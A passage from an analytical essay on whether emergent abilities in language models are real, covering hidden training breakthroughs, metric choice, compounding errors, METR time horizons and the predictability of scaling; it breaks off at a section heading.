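It is unclear how often ordinary pre-training produces such splits. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison of language models trained from different seeds, in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages but some runs differed a lot from the rest. Splits into two equal groups may therefore be common only on tasks near the limit of what a model can learn.

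### Breakthroughs inside a smooth loss

A smooth average loss can be the sum of many small jumps, as in the quantization model. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, went looking for the jumps. Their method, POLCA, splits the change in loss on each token according to the direction in which the parameters moved. To a first approximation, the change in loss on token $x$ between two checkpoints is

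$$L(x;\theta_{t+1}) - L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for all the model's parameters at checkpoint $t$ and each $b$ is a direction in which they can move. The second factor gives the distance that training moved the parameters along $b$. The first gives the effect of such a movement on the loss for $x$. Adding up the terms for one direction over the whole of training gives a curve for each token, and the researchers grouped tokens whose curves had similar shapes.

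One test of POLCA used a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the digits that needed a carry, which made up at most 51 percent of any group. With POLCA, 97 percent of one group were carries. About 36 percent of the POLCA groups had their break after the ordinary loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on the ordinary loss. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, the POLCA groups matched grammatical constructions, such as the words "to" and "from" after an opening clause.

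The carry result is good evidence that the method finds a skill that the loss curves do not separate. It is weaker evidence about emergence, because a model's user could not observe the loss curve along a single direction. If a token's loss falls by 0.5 along one direction and rises by 0.3 along the others, its total loss falls by only 0.2. The researchers found that some pairs of groups did move in opposite directions. They also discarded every token whose loss rose along the direction being studied, which on average removed nearly half of the tokens in the addition experiment and just over half in the English one, so the remaining tokens are more likely to show improvement.

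Their definition of a break also finds one in any curve. It picks the training step at which the curve's slope changes most,

$$\arg\max_t \; \big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

where $f$ is the curve and $\Delta$ is a fixed number of steps. Every curve has such a step, even a gently bending one, so the formula says when the sharpest bend came but not whether it was sharp.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* claims a sudden change in an even smaller model, with 3.6 million parameters, that learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. The paper reports that the change appears in the statistics of the generated words, including the number of correct and incorrect ones, but not in the loss on training or validation text. However, a word is correct only if all its letters are. If the chance of a correct letter rises from 80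 to 95 percent, the chance of a correct five-letter word rises from 33 to 77 percent. Part of the sudden change may therefore be the effect that the mirage paper describes. Of the recent studies, this one provides the weakest evidence for a jump that survives continuous metrics.

### Delayed grammar

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, asked whether pre-training has an equivalent of grokking, in which a model starts to get new examples right long after it has memorised its training examples. Pre-training has no fixed set of training questions, so they built one from BLiMP, a test of sentence pairs that differ only in whether they are grammatical. They marked the phrase containing the error and its relevant context, and checked whether that phrase occurred word for word in the training text. A model counts as right on a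 pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

Models with 60 million parameters reached 80 percent accuracy on familiar phrases before they reached it on unfamiliar ones. The researchers compared this delay with the delays in 1,000 random divisions of the same sentences. For five of the six grammatical phenomena they tested, the difference was significant in at least two of three training runs. Models with 35 and 130 million parameters generally showed the delay too.

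They tracked the change with a continuous measure, the code length of each unfamiliar grammatical phrase, which is the total loss on the phrase in bits. Most of the decrease came during the period of delay. That is consistent with a distinct stage of learning, but the measure covers only the grammatical phrases, so it also falls when a model gets better at predicting common words. The change happened in the first 2,000 training steps, when a model's predictions improve fastest on almost everything. The difference in log-probability between the two sentences of each pair would measure grammar more specifically.

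The study provides stronger evidence of a delay than of a jump. The researchers saved checkpoints only every 100 steps, and they chose phenomena on which accuracy rose late enough and high enough to measure a delay. They did show that a single accuracy curve for grammar can combine groups of sentences that the model learns at different times.

### Abilities that come and go

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found that some large models lost abilities they had acquired earlier in training, whereas grokking and induction heads suggest that abilities stay once acquired. They tested checkpoints of OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion), two model families with public training data and intermediate checkpoints.

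Their prompts contain a superficial pattern that conflicts with the actual task. In one test, the model saw 32 solved sums whose answers were 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum that broke the sequence, such as 68 − 62. A model that continues the sequence answers 33 instead of the correct 6. OLMo3-32B got 81 percent right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. In another test, the model had to infer a historical figure from about 90 harmless facts and then answer further questions about the person. For one figure, accuracy on the further questions swung between 20 and 95 percent at neighbouring checkpoints, although the model named the person correctly about 90 percent of the time.

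To test the metric-artifact explanation, Wen and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of the incorrect one, and the swings remained. These swings are stronger evidence against that explanation than a steep rise would be, because rescaling the vertical axis cannot turn a fall followed by a recovery into steady progress. The models' scores on ten common datasets stayed level throughout, so the models were not unstable in general.

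The size of the swings is less informative than their direction. The 494 prompts in the number test are almost identical in form, so a modest shift in the balance between copying a pattern and calculating could change nearly all the answers at once. Suppose that on every prompt the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and that of the wrong answer rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Accuracy then falls from 100 percent to zero, while the continuous score falls only from 0.2 to −0.2.

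It is also uncertain how sudden the changes were. Wen and colleagues found that a single training step made a negligible difference to the answers, and the checkpoints at 81 and 0 percent are 20 billion tokens of training apart, so the model may have changed gradually between them. The researchers attribute the swings to different circuits competing for limited space in the network, with the outcome depending on recent training data. In a small experiment, they could stabilise either behaviour by choosing the text the model was trained on next, which supports the claim about recent data.

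The swings did affect later training. After the same further training in mathematics, the checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens, which had done well on these tests, scored 36.3 percent on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. The checkpoint at 4.9 trillion, which had done badly, scored 29.8 percent.

### Training time and model size

Wei and colleagues defined emergence by comparing smaller models with larger ones. A jump within one training run is different and need not lead to a jump between model sizes. Induction heads, for example, appear after a few billion tokens in models of every size with at least two layers, and developers now train even small models on far more tokens than that. All these models have induction heads by the end of training, so a graph comparing the finished models shows no jump.

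A sudden change during training can also appear as a sudden change across model sizes if larger models reach it after fewer tokens. Suppose models with 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters suddenly gain an ability after 400, 200, 100 and 50 billion training tokens, respectively. If a developer trains all four on 150 billion tokens, only the two larger models will have the ability. If the developer trains them on 500 billion, all four will have it.

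Some abilities seem to work this way. SmolLM2 needed far more training text than the larger OLMo-7B-0424 to learn to use option letters, though the two models also differ in their training data. Wen and colleagues report that their smaller models took longer to move beyond superficial patterns or never did. If abilities depend mainly on pre-training loss, as Du and colleagues found, then more training and more parameters are partly interchangeable, and a threshold that appears as one increases should also appear as the other increases.

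Swings like those in OLMo3 can make comparisons between model sizes misleading. If a graph shows only the final checkpoint for each size, an ability could seem to appear in the larger model only because the smaller model's training stopped when its score was temporarily low. The 2022 definition treats each model as having a fixed set of abilities, which is not true on some tests.

The survey by Barez and colleagues lists sharp changes under continuous metrics as evidence against the critique, but describes them as occurring "during single training runs". It also describes a proposal to combine three kinds of evidence: a transition during training, an emergent trend across model sizes, and clusters of outcomes across seeds. A mechanism that shows all three is a good candidate for a separate functional part of the model.

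*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* comes closest to meeting this standard, because it varies both size and seed. But its addition models are tiny, and their size changes by whole layers or heads, so the study can't rule out a gradual transition between, say, two layers and three. Large models have dozens of layers, far more than a minimum of two or three, and their limits may be less sharp. For MMLU, the study compared only two sizes. To test a jump from Wei's list in the same way, a developer would have to train many copies of models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, at several sizes on either side of the jump, and measure each model's loss on the task.

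## Whether all-or-nothing success is the right measure

A jump that comes entirely from the scoring rule can still matter to the people who use a model. Wei argued this in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a May 2023 blog post. He accepted that some jumps disappear under continuous metrics, but argued that people need the whole answer to be right, so exact match measures what matters to them, and a jump in exact match is therefore a real change in what the model can do.

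### From users' needs to abilities

Wei illustrates the first step with the sum 15 + 23. Someone who asks for it wants only 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei sees little use in giving it partial credit, and any rule for how much to give would be arbitrary. Researchers also work to raise whatever score a benchmark reports, so he wants benchmarks to reward the behaviour people want. The argument is convincing for sums, and Wei claims it only for "many tasks".

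The second step also assumes that the metric counts the same answers as correct that a user would. A person would accept "38", "thirty-eight" or "The answer is 38", but only one of them passes a strict text comparison. Exact match can therefore reject answers that a user would accept, as it did for the Qwen2.5 runs that scored near zero on MMLU because their answers were not in the required format. Multiple-choice accuracy can instead count a success where a user would see a failure, since people with a real question seldom have four options to choose from.

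The third step is true if "what the model can do" means what users can do with it, because they can put the model to new uses when the share of usable answers rises from almost none to most. But the phrase can also mean what the model has learned, and people's need for complete answers is not evidence about that.

Wei argues separately that the model itself changes. He points out that some tasks still show a sharp rise at the same threshold under metrics with partial credit. He also cites chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This makes small models' answers worse and large models' answers much better, a reversal that rescaling the vertical axis cannot remove.

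### Tasks that need every step

In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak defends measuring whole-task success by comparing a language model to an athlete learning to jump over a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump increases steadily with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once that height gets close to a metre. The hurdle is part of the task, so the sharp rise correctly describes her results.

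Barak argues that many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require success at several smaller tasks. In a long chain of reasoning, one mistake can make every later step wrong. The mirage paper multiplied the probabilities of getting each token right, and the same multiplication then applies to steps, but here the all-or-nothing rule comes from the task rather than the metric. For example, a proof with one invalid step does not prove its conclusion, even if a grader gives it partial credit.

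He adds that people often cannot break a task into simpler steps before they have solved it. That limits the critique's proposed remedy. Edit distance and the log-probability of the correct answer both require a known answer, which is available for addition but not for an open problem in mathematics. A checker may be able to confirm a finished proof, but nobody can measure how close an unfinished attempt is to succeeding.

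### What both sides can accept

Critics can accept all of this and still object that the right metric for deciding whether to use a model may mislead researchers about what changed inside it.

In the earlier worked example, the imaginary model family goes from practically useless on 20-token answers at 1 billion parameters to right about one time in six at 100 billion, while the probability of each correct token rises only gradually. That improvement is important for users, but it doesn't show that a new mechanism appeared at around 10 billion parameters.

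So Wei and Schaeffer can both be right that people need whole answers, and that success at producing them can rise steeply while the underlying predictions improve smoothly. The published version of the mirage paper comes close to making this point in its limitations section. The two sides conflict when one treats a steep rise as proof of a sudden internal change, or a smooth loss curve as proof that users gained no new ability.

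The 2022 definition allows both readings because it doesn't specify when an ability counts as "present". A researcher could say that a model with a 0.09 percent success rate has the ability but rarely shows it, while a user would say the model lacks it. Wei also agrees that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it could forecast exact match, but whether it can is a separate question from which of the two scores matters.

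### The value of a partly right answer

Partial credit is useful only if a better score means a more useful answer. In arithmetic, edit distance often doesn't meet this condition. For example, the correct answer to 1,250 + 2,600 is 3,850. If each digit is one token, an output of 8,850 is one edit away from the answer but wrong by 5,000, while an output of 3,849 is two edits away but wrong by only 1. Edit distance ranks the first output higher, although only the second would help someone estimate a budget. The size of the numerical error would be a better score for that purpose, but an accountant who needs the exact total could use neither output.

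A single wrong character in a program can have very different effects. In Python, leaving out the colon after a condition stops the program from running. Writing "<" instead of "<=" may cause an error for just one input value, and a spelling mistake in a comment has no effect. All three programs are about one edit away from the correct one. The share of tests passed is a more meaningful form of partial credit than edit distance, though a program that passes nine tests out of ten is useless to someone who mainly needs the behavior checked by the tenth.

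Translation is different because a text with one wrong word is usually still useful, though a wrong platform number in directions to a train is an exception. Exact match is also a poor measure of translation because most sentences have many good translations. If a model's exact-match score jumped while readers found its translations gradually more useful, the jump would be misleading by Wei's own standard.

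Some technical work also has a natural scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real speedups of about 1 and 1.5 percent, respectively. METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 on each one-percent speedup. Every fraction of a percent has some value here, so scoring agents only as pass or fail would discard useful information.

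For other work, a user's threshold may be so high that no current model reaches it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. That result is what matters to someone deciding whether to hand over the work, but it doesn't show which model came closest or how far that model still has to improve.

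### Retries and automatic checks

How people use a model also affects which score matters. If software can check each answer, as it can for many programs and formal proofs, one success among several attempts may be enough. With a success rate of $q$ per attempt and $k$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

The next table applies this to the same imaginary model family and its 20-token answers. The last row is for someone who can't check the answers and needs five different ones to all be right.

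| Parameters | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.0001% | 0.09% | 3% | 17% | 42% |
| At least one success in 10 attempts | 0.0008% | 0.9% | 26% | 85% | 99.5% |
| At least one success in 100 attempts | 0.008% | 9% | 95% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Five unchecked answers, all right | nearly 0 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 | 0.02% | 1.3% |

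The same models, with the same probabilities of success, gain the ability at different scales depending on what the user needs. For someone who can make 100 attempts and check the answers, it appears between 1 and 10 billion parameters, but for someone who needs five correct answers in a row without checking them, it has barely appeared at a trillion.

Retries also make the rise steeper. With 100 attempts, success climbs from 9 to 95 percent within a tenfold increase in size, whereas the success rate for a single attempt in this family can rise by at most about 25 percentage points over that range. A smooth improvement per token can therefore produce a sudden change in what users get, even without an unusual fall in the loss or greedy decoding.

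The calculation assumes a perfect checker. If the checker accepted every right answer but also 1 percent of wrong ones, then at a success rate of 0.09 percent, about 92 percent of the accepted answers would be wrong. The calculation also assumes that every item is equally hard for the model. On an item that the model always gets wrong, a hundred attempts are no better than one.

### How far small errors carry

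Longer tasks raise the required reliability of each step. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and one error ruins the task, all $n$ steps succeed with probability $p^n$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solved this for the number of steps at which the success rate falls to $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets 90 percent of steps right completes a 7-step task about half the time. At 99 percent, it completes a 69-step task about half the time, and at 99.9 percent, a 693-step task. Each doubling of the length at which the model succeeds half the time requires a smaller gain in accuracy per step. Going from 1 step to 2 requires raising accuracy from 50 to 70.7 percent, but going from 32 to 64 requires raising it only from 97.9 to 98.9 percent.

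The mirage paper's multiplication of per-step accuracies also applies to models that rarely make errors. Sinha and colleagues warn that single-step scores can make large practical gains look like stagnation. On a test of 100 single steps, models with 99 and 99.9 percent accuracy would usually be hard to tell apart because both get almost every step right, although the second can complete tasks ten times as long. Exact match has a similar problem with small models, which fail almost every item.

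They tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had 4 to 32 billion parameters. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent success on the whole task within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, success would not have fallen below 50 percent until turn 69. Larger models still kept going for clearly more turns than smaller ones.

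The models did worse than the formula predicts because their accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors there were in the earlier answers, the more the model made at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when all the earlier answers were right, but they too got worse when some were wrong. One mistake therefore made the next more likely, whereas $p^n$ assumes that errors are independent.

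Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues then measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without written reasoning, models as large as DeepSeek-V3 could do no more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. The researchers say that success on their task is necessary for long real-world tasks, but not sufficient. Real work often allows several correct plans, and the model may be able to detect and correct a mistake.

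### Time horizons at 80 and 50 percent

For more realistic tasks, METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. It fits a curve to an agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon comes from the same curve.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the decline with length. An agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate would then fall like the amount of a radioactive substance, with the 50 percent horizon $T_{50}$ as the half-life:

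$$\text{success}(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}, \qquad \frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

METR's two horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, were 15 and 59 minutes. Ord considered the ratio of 0.25 close enough, given the noise in the data.

The fit is worse for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts its 80 percent horizon at about 3.1 hours and its 50 percent horizon at 16 hours or more, so the ratio is at most 0.19. If the failure rate were constant, an 80 percent horizon of 3.1 hours would imply a 50 percent horizon of 9.6 hours. Given its success on long tasks, the agent fails more often on fairly short ones than a constant rate would predict.

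One possible reason is that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his earlier hypothesis in February 2026 after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton used a more flexible curve:

$$\text{success}(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant when $k$ is 1 and falls over time when $k$ is smaller. Every AI model had a $k$ significantly below 1, typically around 0.6, while the human value was about 0.37. The ratio of the two horizons is then $0.32^{1/k}$, or about 0.15 for a $k$ of 0.6. The figures for Mythos Preview are compatible with that.

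The same pattern can arise if each task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 5 hours on half the tasks and 100 hours on the rest. Its overall success rate falls to 80 percent at 3.4 hours and to 50 percent at about 16, much like the figures for Mythos Preview. Most early failures come from the hard half. As tasks get longer, failures rise more slowly, because the agent already fails on much of the hard half and rarely fails on the easy half. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

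METR's repeated runs show that difficulty does vary. GPT-5 has a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so an agent with an even chance on every task would succeed in all six runs on only one task in 64.

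This also limits the benefit of retries. If the agent had an even chance on every task, six attempts and a perfect checker would raise its success rate from 50 to 98 percent. If it always solves a third of the tasks, has an even chance on another third, and cannot solve the rest, the same retries raise the rate from 50 to only about 66 percent.

Data from real work also suggest that success falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success on the company's own research tasks rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Under a constant failure rate, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so the figures for the longer tasks would have been about 5 and 21 percent. Hamilton's curve with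 a $k$ of 0.6 gives 11 and 31 percent, which is closer. Success rates also differed greatly by kind of task, at 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

This counts against the assumption that every hour of every task carries the same independent risk, but it doesn't refute Barak's weaker claim that a task is a chain of steps that must all succeed. The aggregate curve could reflect a risk that falls as each task goes on, a mixture of easy and hard tasks, or both. Sinha and colleagues even found a rising failure rate on a task whose steps were all alike, in models that did not reason first.

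Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty for the models hardly changed as human time rose from 2 to 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose roughly with the logarithm of human time. Progress from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Both horizons for Mythos Preview are longer than 30 minutes, but METR fits a single curve to tasks of all lengths, so the flat stretch could still affect their ratio.

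### Limits of the horizon figures

Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50 percent success is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95 or 99 percent. A user would want those higher success rates for unsupervised work. METR explains that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

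Calculating the 99 percent horizon from the 50 percent horizon does not solve the problem, because the result depends on the curve assumed. For a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99 percent horizon of about 14 minutes, and Hamilton's curve with a $k$ of 0.6 implies about 50 seconds. Ord notes that METR's own type of curve gives a figure about 20 times longer than Hamilton's, and that the data do not show which is right.

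The 50 percent horizons of the best models are also very uncertain. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because its current set has too few tasks that are hard enough. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The ratio for Mythos Preview is therefore a reason to doubt that the failure rate is constant, but it does not show precisely how far agents depart from a constant rate.

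METR's tasks are also neater than most work, because they are self-contained and software can score them. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists other differences that METR acknowledges, including that the tasks involve no other agents and that few of them penalise mistakes. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the need to score results mechanically as success or failure favours clear-cut tasks over messy ones. All-or-nothing scoring can therefore lead to a choice of tasks that overstates a model's usefulness, even though it gives no credit for partly correct answers.

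METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. It includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. One such task was to design new evaluations of AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Like the near-zero scores on three-digit addition in 2020, that result doesn't show how close the models came to succeeding.

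## Whether smooth progress is predictable progress

A continuous metric would help even people who need whole answers if it could forecast when a larger model will start producing them. Schaeffer and colleagues imply that it can. According to their abstract, continuous metrics produce "smooth, continuous, predictable changes in model performance", and they repeat those three adjectives together throughout the paper. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Koyejo calls the transition "much more predictable than people give it credit for". Schaeffer went further in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming".

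The experiments tested whether progress was smooth but not whether it was predictable. The researchers predicted the effect of changing the metric, enlarging the test or lengthening the answer. They did not test whether they could extrapolate the score of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model from those of the three smaller models. Four scores can lie on a smooth curve even if nobody could have predicted the fourth from the other three.

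### Smooth curves that nobody could extend

The table shows the success rates of two imaginary model families that follow the same kind of S-shaped curve:

$$\text{success} = \frac{K}{1+K/z}$$

Here $K$ is the ceiling, and $z$ is proportional to size. When $z$ is small, the success rate is almost equal to $z$, whatever the ceiling.

| Parameters | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
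|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family with a ceiling of 90% | 0.10% | 0.99% | 9.0% | 47% | 83% |
| Family with a ceiling of 20% | 0.10% | 0.95% | 6.7% | 17% | 20% |

Both curves are perfectly smooth, but a forecaster who has only the two smallest models must distinguish 0.99 percent from 0.95 percent to know whether the ability will become reliable. That would take roughly 300,000 answers and knowledge of the curve's exact formula. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter discussing the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues made the general point that S-curves are extremely hard to predict before they bend.

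Another commenter in the same discussion compared the claim that models will suddenly become competent hackers at $10^{28}$ operations of training compute with the claim that they will do so at a level nobody can foresee. Both describe a jump, but the commenter would worry far more about the second, because a known threshold gives people time to prepare.

### Metrics chosen in hindsight

A researcher can find the scale that straightens a rising curve only after seeing the curve, including the large model's score. One LessWrong commenter argued that the mirage paper relied on hindsight in a similar way. Benchmark designers had chosen accuracy before anyone knew how it would scale, whereas the paper used edit distance and the Brier score, each for a different kind of task, to explain away jumps that researchers had already seen.

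Another commenter replied that partial credit is an obvious idea, and proposed a test. If progress on most benchmarks continues to look gradual under the same two metrics, the charge of fitting the metric to the data becomes much weaker. The charge was already weak for the Brier score, which was one of BIG-Bench's own metrics before the mirage paper used it. But the proposed test again measures smoothness. To test predictability, researchers would have to fix the metric and the formula for the curve and publish a forecast before training the larger model.

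Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the mirage paper does not explain which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so the abilities are "still unpredictable". She is a little harsh about which metrics, since the paper's algebra does identify exact match on long answers. But she is right about the timing, because the formula can predict when the improvement will occur only if its constants for the task are known, and the paper does not estimate them from small models.

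People want to know whether the model now in training will have a given ability. Under a sharper criterion, also from the LessWrong discussion, the ability's emergence is a mirage if and only if extrapolating a smooth substitute can answer that question. One participant complained of not knowing at what perplexity a model can restructure a large program on its own. Wei described the missing forecast as having two steps: predicting the large model's loss from smaller models, then converting that loss into an exact-match score. In May 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that this worked.

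The criterion is the right standard for the critics' claim about predictability, but it is too strict for judging the whole critique. A scoring rule can create a jump even if nobody can forecast where it will fall, so the critics could still be right about sharpness.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a forecaster expects a future model to get each token right with a probability of 0.95, give or take 0.01. For an answer of 50 tokens, the exact-match forecast is

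$$0.95^{50} = 7.7\%, \qquad 0.94^{50} = 4.5\%, \qquad 0.96^{50} = 13\%$$

An error of about 1 percent in the per-token probability produces a nearly threefold range in the score. With 200-token answers, the highest score would be almost seventy times the lowest.

The error grows this much because a mistake in the scaling curve shifts the forecast for all 50 tokens in the same direction. If the forecast were instead off by 0.01 independently at each token, most of the errors would cancel, and the score would typically fall between about 7.1 and 8.3 percent.

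Such mistakes are easy to make. Changing the probability from 0.95 to 0.94 or 0.96 changes the per-token loss by about 20 percent. So does an error of 0.04 in the exponent of a power law extrapolated to a model 100 times as large. How much this changes the timing depends on how fast the loss is falling. To make up for a loss 20 percent above the forecast, a developer needs a model 1.8 times as large if the exponent is −0.30, as in the earlier worked example, but 11 times as large with Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of −0.076. These factors don't depend on the length of the answer.

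Predicting even the loss requires careful experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. The result depended mainly on how thoroughly they had tuned the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. They warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss. They also rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, but note that researchers often cannot predict those abilities in advance. So a regular relationship between loss and ability may become visible only after the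 models are trained.

The relationship between loss and task performance is even less regular. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published data and found that task performance closely fit a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend.

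### Forecasts from repeated sampling

Hu and colleagues provide the best early evidence for the critics. They used PassUntil, which samples answers until one or two pass, to measure models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and forecast the pass rate of a model with 2.4 billion.

Their simpler method averaged the pass rates over all questions and fitted the formula $e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$ to the averages. A more detailed method fitted each question separately. Some questions were so hard that the small models almost never passed them, which left too little data to fit. For these, the researchers extrapolated the loss on the correct answer to the larger model, then converted it into a pass rate using the relationship they had observed on easier questions. This closely resembles the two-step forecast that Wei had called an open question five months earlier.

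The table compares the forecasts with the results on the programming benchmark HumanEval and two BIG-Bench tasks. The two series of models differed in their training data.

| | HumanEval, series 1 | HumanEval, series 2 | Date Understanding, series 2 | Emoji Movie, series 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured pass rate | 5.99% | 4.28% | 0.346% | 0.261% |
| Forecast from averages | 6.55% | 5.19% | 0.377% | 0.238% |
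| Relative error | 9% | 21% | 9% | 9% |
| Forecast by question | 5.99% | 4.40% | 0.352% | 0.311% |
| Relative error | 0.05% | 3% | 2% | 19% |

The abstract reports the error of 0.05 percent, the smallest of the four. The largest error was on Emoji Movie, the supposedly emergent task, where the detailed method did worse than the simple one.

The measurements are also too rough to support agreement to within 0.05 percent. A model that passes an item once in 100 attempts on average will sometimes pass on its first try, and a procedure that stops there records a rate of 100 percent. The recorded rate for such an item averages 4.7 percent if sampling stops at the first pass and 1.9 percent if it stops at the second. The forecasts and the measured rates share this bias, so comparing them is fair, but the closest match must be partly luck.

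The forecasts extended only to a model 1.6 times the size of the largest one used in the fit. Because the researchers scaled the training text with model size, that model took about 2.6 times the compute. This gap is relevant because Wei had written that some behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the compute, but it is much smaller than the gaps in the GPT-3 family. All the pass rates were also below 6 percent, so no forecast extended into the steep part of a curve.

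Hu and colleagues also reported where their method failed. They tried eight BIG-Bench tasks in which the model has to pick up an unnatural pattern from examples in the prompt. On five, the success rate accelerated in a way their formula could not fit. They fitted a different curve to the results they already had for these five tasks and did not attempt a forecast. On the other three, at least one of the smallest models never passed in 100,000 attempts.

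Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several circuits for the same task and succeed if any of them works. Suppose one circuit improves slowly with size, with a success rate of $e^{-8N^{-0.1}}$, and another improves quickly, with a success rate of $e^{-50N^{-0.6}}$, where $N$ is the size relative to the smallest model. At sizes 1 and 10, almost all the successes come from the slow circuit, which succeeds 0.03 and 0.17 percent of the time. Extending its curve gives 0.6 percent at size 100 and 1.8 percent at size 1,000, but the fast circuit's success rates at those sizes are 4.3 and 45 percent. Both circuits improve smoothly and follow the scaling law exactly, yet a forecast from the two small models is wrong by a factor of 25 at size 1,000. They call their own test of this hypothesis superficial, but the example requires only two curves with different slopes, whether or not the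 hypothesis is true of real models.

Other researchers have looked for easier tasks that help predict performance on harder ones before models can do the harder ones. Berti and colleagues report that one such study found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable.

### Proxy metrics from expert solutions

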